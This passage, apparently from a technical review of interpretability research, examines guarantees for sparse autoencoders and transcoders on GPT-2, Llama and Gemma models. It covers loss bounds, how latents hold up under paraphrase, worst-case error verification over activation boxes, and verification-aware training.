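Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a bound informative if it is lower than the loss of a uniform guess, which is 15.6 bits for GPT-2. This is a very weak standard. GPT-2 itself scores 7.2 bits, and because of the smoothing, even a model that always gave the correct token a probability of zero would score 16.6 bits, one bit worse than the uniform guess.

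The bound also includes the SAE's added loss twice. If the SAE raises the loss on nearly every passage, then $R(S)$ is already about $R(M) + \epsilon$, and adding the gap again gives $R(M) + 2\epsilon$. Leaving aside missing latents, an SAE for Llama-3-8B can therefore pass, given enough test text, as long as it adds less than about 5.8 bits per token, half the difference between 5.3 and 17.0 bits.

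The layer 20 SAE still passes the stricter bound with 450,000 passages, even though it changes the model's most likely token 64% of the time and lowers the model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, from 63% to 44%. By the formula above, the simpler bound would need only about 300 passages.

Testing the original model without any SAE is an easier way to bound its loss. For GPT-2, this gives a bound of 7.62 bits from the same 2,000 passages, compared with 9.18. The researchers acknowledge this, but they aim to find out whether the SAE version preserves enough to support a bound. For that purpose, the gap between the two versions' losses is more informative than the total. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to this gap over 10,000 passages, shows with 95% confidence that the SAE at layer 30 changes Llama's loss by at most 1.12 bits per token on average.

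The guarantee also applies only to text similar to the test text, and 32 tokens is short. Gao and colleagues found that later positions are harder to reconstruct, and in *Gemma Scope* the error of residual-stream SAEs rose with position before levelling off. Bounds for longer documents could therefore be higher. When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal replaced 15% of the tokens with random ones, the bounds stayed below the uniform guess, but they did not on entirely random text.

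### Latents under paraphrase

The active latents can change completely when a sentence is reworded, even if the loss is bounded. People who rely on a latent's description would usually want the latent to stay active when the meaning stays the same.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often a latent that is active on a text remains active on a paraphrase. They trained TopK SAEs of three widths for layer 8 of GPT-2, with 32, 64 or 128 active latents. Common latents, which fire at least half the time, were very stable. Rare latents, which fire between 0.5% and 5% of the time, were much less stable, and their stability depended far more on the number of active latents than on the width. Averaged over widths, rare latents remained active 64.5% of the time with 32 active latents and 49.7% with 128, although reconstruction error fell as the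 number of active latents increased.

The TopK rule helps explain this trade-off. With more active latents, the values on either side of the cutoff lie closer together, so a small change in the activation can reorder them. Latents nearest the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. In one case, a rare latent just inside the cutoff, at rank 128, fell to rank 155 after a paraphrase that kept the sentence's content.

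Huang and colleagues then added a training term that penalizes a latent active on the original text if its value on the paraphrase, $a_i(x')$, does not exceed those just below the cutoff by a margin $\gamma$:

$$\max\big(0,\; \gamma - (a_i(x') - B(x'))\big),$$

where $B(x')$ is a smooth average of the values just below the cutoff. On new texts, the survival rate of rare latents rose from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no change in reconstruction error. The gain was only 1.7 percentage points in a Qwen model, and a Gemma model showed a slight loss. For these tests the researchers averaged each text's activations into one vector before encoding it, so the rates may differ for individual tokens.

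Adding information can also switch latents off. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, put adjectives before a noun, as in "yellow shovel", and found that this typically switched off 20 to 60% of the latents active on the noun alone. Of the lost latents that had been active on the phrase in earlier layers, about 80% were close to their threshold on the noun rather than strongly suppressed. This result may not carry over to paraphrases, but it fits the finding that many latents are only barely active.

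### Worst-case error near an input

Testing more paraphrases can never rule out a worse one. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore replaced the list of paraphrases with a continuous set of activations and bounded the error over all of it. They call a component $\delta$-equivalent to the model on a set $\mathcal H$ if, for every activation $h$ in the set,

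$$\lVert h - \mathrm{SAE}(h)\rVert_\infty \le \delta \qquad\text{or, for a transcoder,}\qquad \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(h) - \mathrm{TC}(h)\rVert_\infty \le \delta.$$

The subscript $\infty$ means the largest error in any single coordinate. (This $\delta$ is an error, not the failure probability of the previous bound.)

The set is a box built from the activations at one target word in a sentence and its paraphrases. The box spans the lowest to the highest recorded value of each coordinate. It contains all the recorded activations, but also combinations of values that may not arise from any text.

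The smallest valid $\delta$ is usually too hard to compute, but it can be bounded from both sides. A gradient-based search for points in the box with large errors gives a lower bound on the worst error. For an upper bound, a verification program passes the whole box through the component and the model's layer at once. It handles linear steps directly and encloses each nonlinear function between two parallel lines. The resulting set contains every possible error and may contain impossible ones, so the upper bound is guaranteed to hold but may be loose. Checking one sentence at one layer took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

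Like squared error, this measure ignores how much each part of an activation affects the model's output. In the earlier activation $(10, 1)$, only the second coordinate affects the model's choice of verb. If each coordinate can vary by 0.5, an SAE that keeps only the first coordinate has a worst-case error of 1.5, while one that keeps only the second has a worst-case error of 10.5. The first SAE gets the better bound even though it discards the coordinate the model uses to choose the verb.

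In GPT-2, the SAE at layer 1 had a typical worst-case error below 1, but both the upper and lower bounds on this error rose in later layers. Because the lower bound rose too, overestimates by the verification program can't explain the increase. Errors were generally larger for transcoders, which have to imitate a computation rather than copy an activation.

Ladner and Althoff also use these boxes to test how much the strongest latents might change. They compare the top 20 latents on the original sentence with the top 20 at the worst point they could find. Their score divides the number of shared latents by the number that appear in either set, so 14 shared latents give $14/26$, or 0.54. The table shows averages over layers for boxes built from three kinds of paraphrase.

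| Model | Component | One synonym | Synonyms for all earlier content words | Full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | SAE | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
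| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | SAE | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

Transcoders were more stable than SAEs in GPT-2 but less stable in the other three models that had both, so neither type is clearly better. The scores are for the worst point in the box, and actual paraphrases should usually keep more of the top 20. The test is also harder because each target word was the one with the most dictionary senses in its sentence.

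### Training on whole sets of inputs

Ladner and Althoff then fine-tuned the SAE for layer 6 of GPT-2 on 600 sentences. At each step, they passed a box of activations through the SAE and computed a set that contains every possible error. The loss gave 90% of the weight to the reconstruction error at the centre of the box and 10% to a measure of the size of this set. Compared with standard training, this verification-aware training lowered the proven bound on the worst error by about 90%. The average number of active latents fell from 74.4 to 13.9, although the loss had no sparsity term.

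The trained SAE is still far from a close match. The median proven bound on the error was 50.5, while the box for a typical test sentence extended no more than 0.69 from its centre in any coordinate. The true worst error may be much smaller, but the proof doesn't establish that.

Training also increased reconstruction error on the original sentences. The researchers call this increase slight, but a further experiment suggests that it may not be. They gave all coordinates the same range and trained a separate SAE for each size of box. Training reduced the median bound from 320 to 95 when every coordinate could vary by 0.1, but raised it from 11 to 30 when they could vary by only 0.01. Most of the error in such a small box is probably already present at its centre, so the trained SAE seems to have become less accurate there in exchange for more stability across larger boxes.

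The gain in stability did not extend to which latents ranked highest. A latent is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest possible value anywhere in the box. After training, only 2 or 3 of the top 20 met this condition, a slight improvement on the original SAE. Since the trained SAE has fewer than 14 active latents on average, its top 20 will often include inactive ones, and changes among those hardly matter.

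Geometry makes the condition hard to meet. If every coordinate can vary by $r$, the input to a latent with reading direction $w$ can vary by

$$\pm\, r\sum_i \lvert w_i\rvert.$$

For a typical direction of length 1 in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the absolute values of the coordinates sum to about 22, so a variation of 0.5 per coordinate can move the latent's input by 11 in either direction. The full shift occurs only if every coordinate's change pushes the input the same way, which would rarely happen with real paraphrases. Even after training, an average of 5,569 latents could become active somewhere in a single sentence's box.

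Some changes in the latents may also be correct, since a faithful component should reflect real changes in the model. The model's own next-token prediction changed on 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases. Ladner and Althoff attribute the low number of preserved latents to this fragility.

That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the prediction stayed the same on the other 79%. Reporting the overlap separately for those cases would help distinguish an unstable SAE from an unstable model, but the paper does not do this. Even that breakdown would be imperfect evidence, since activations can change without changing the top token, and the top token can change just because two tokens were nearly tied. There is independent evidence that SAEs contribute to the problem. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues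 (2025) found that small changes to a text can shift the latents without notably affecting the model's activations.

### What the guarantees cover

The bound on the expected loss accounts for the later layers and applies to unseen text of the same kind, but it allows large failures on individual passages. The worst-case bound holds at every point in a box, but it covers only one layer and one sentence at a time and does not account for how later layers use the activation.

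The worst-case bound can detect some errors in mechanism that the loss bound misses. Olah's transcoder gives the right output at the point it has memorized, $(1, 1, 1)$, so it adds no loss there. But if all three numbers drop to 0.9, its memorized latent falls to $2 \times 2.7 - 5 = 0.4$, and the worst error in a box extending 0.1 in each direction from $(1, 1, 1)$ is at least 0.5. A small error throughout a box means the component and the layer respond similarly to changes within it. The bounds proven so far for GPT-2 are too large to show this.

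Neither guarantee covers what a latent means, because neither formula includes the latents' descriptions. Swapping the descriptions "legal terms" and "a closing bracket is due" between two latents would not change either bound. The guarantee in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* concerns refitted classifiers and does not cover meaning either.

Neither guarantee certifies the mechanism of a whole model. The cross-layer transcoder that skips a step in the XOR model reproduces every output exactly, so a bound on the loss could not reveal the shortcut. Ladner and Althoff propose verifying a whole model block by block, by proving that every possible output of one block lies inside the box assumed for the next. Their current boxes are too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2, and larger boxes would loosen the error bounds.
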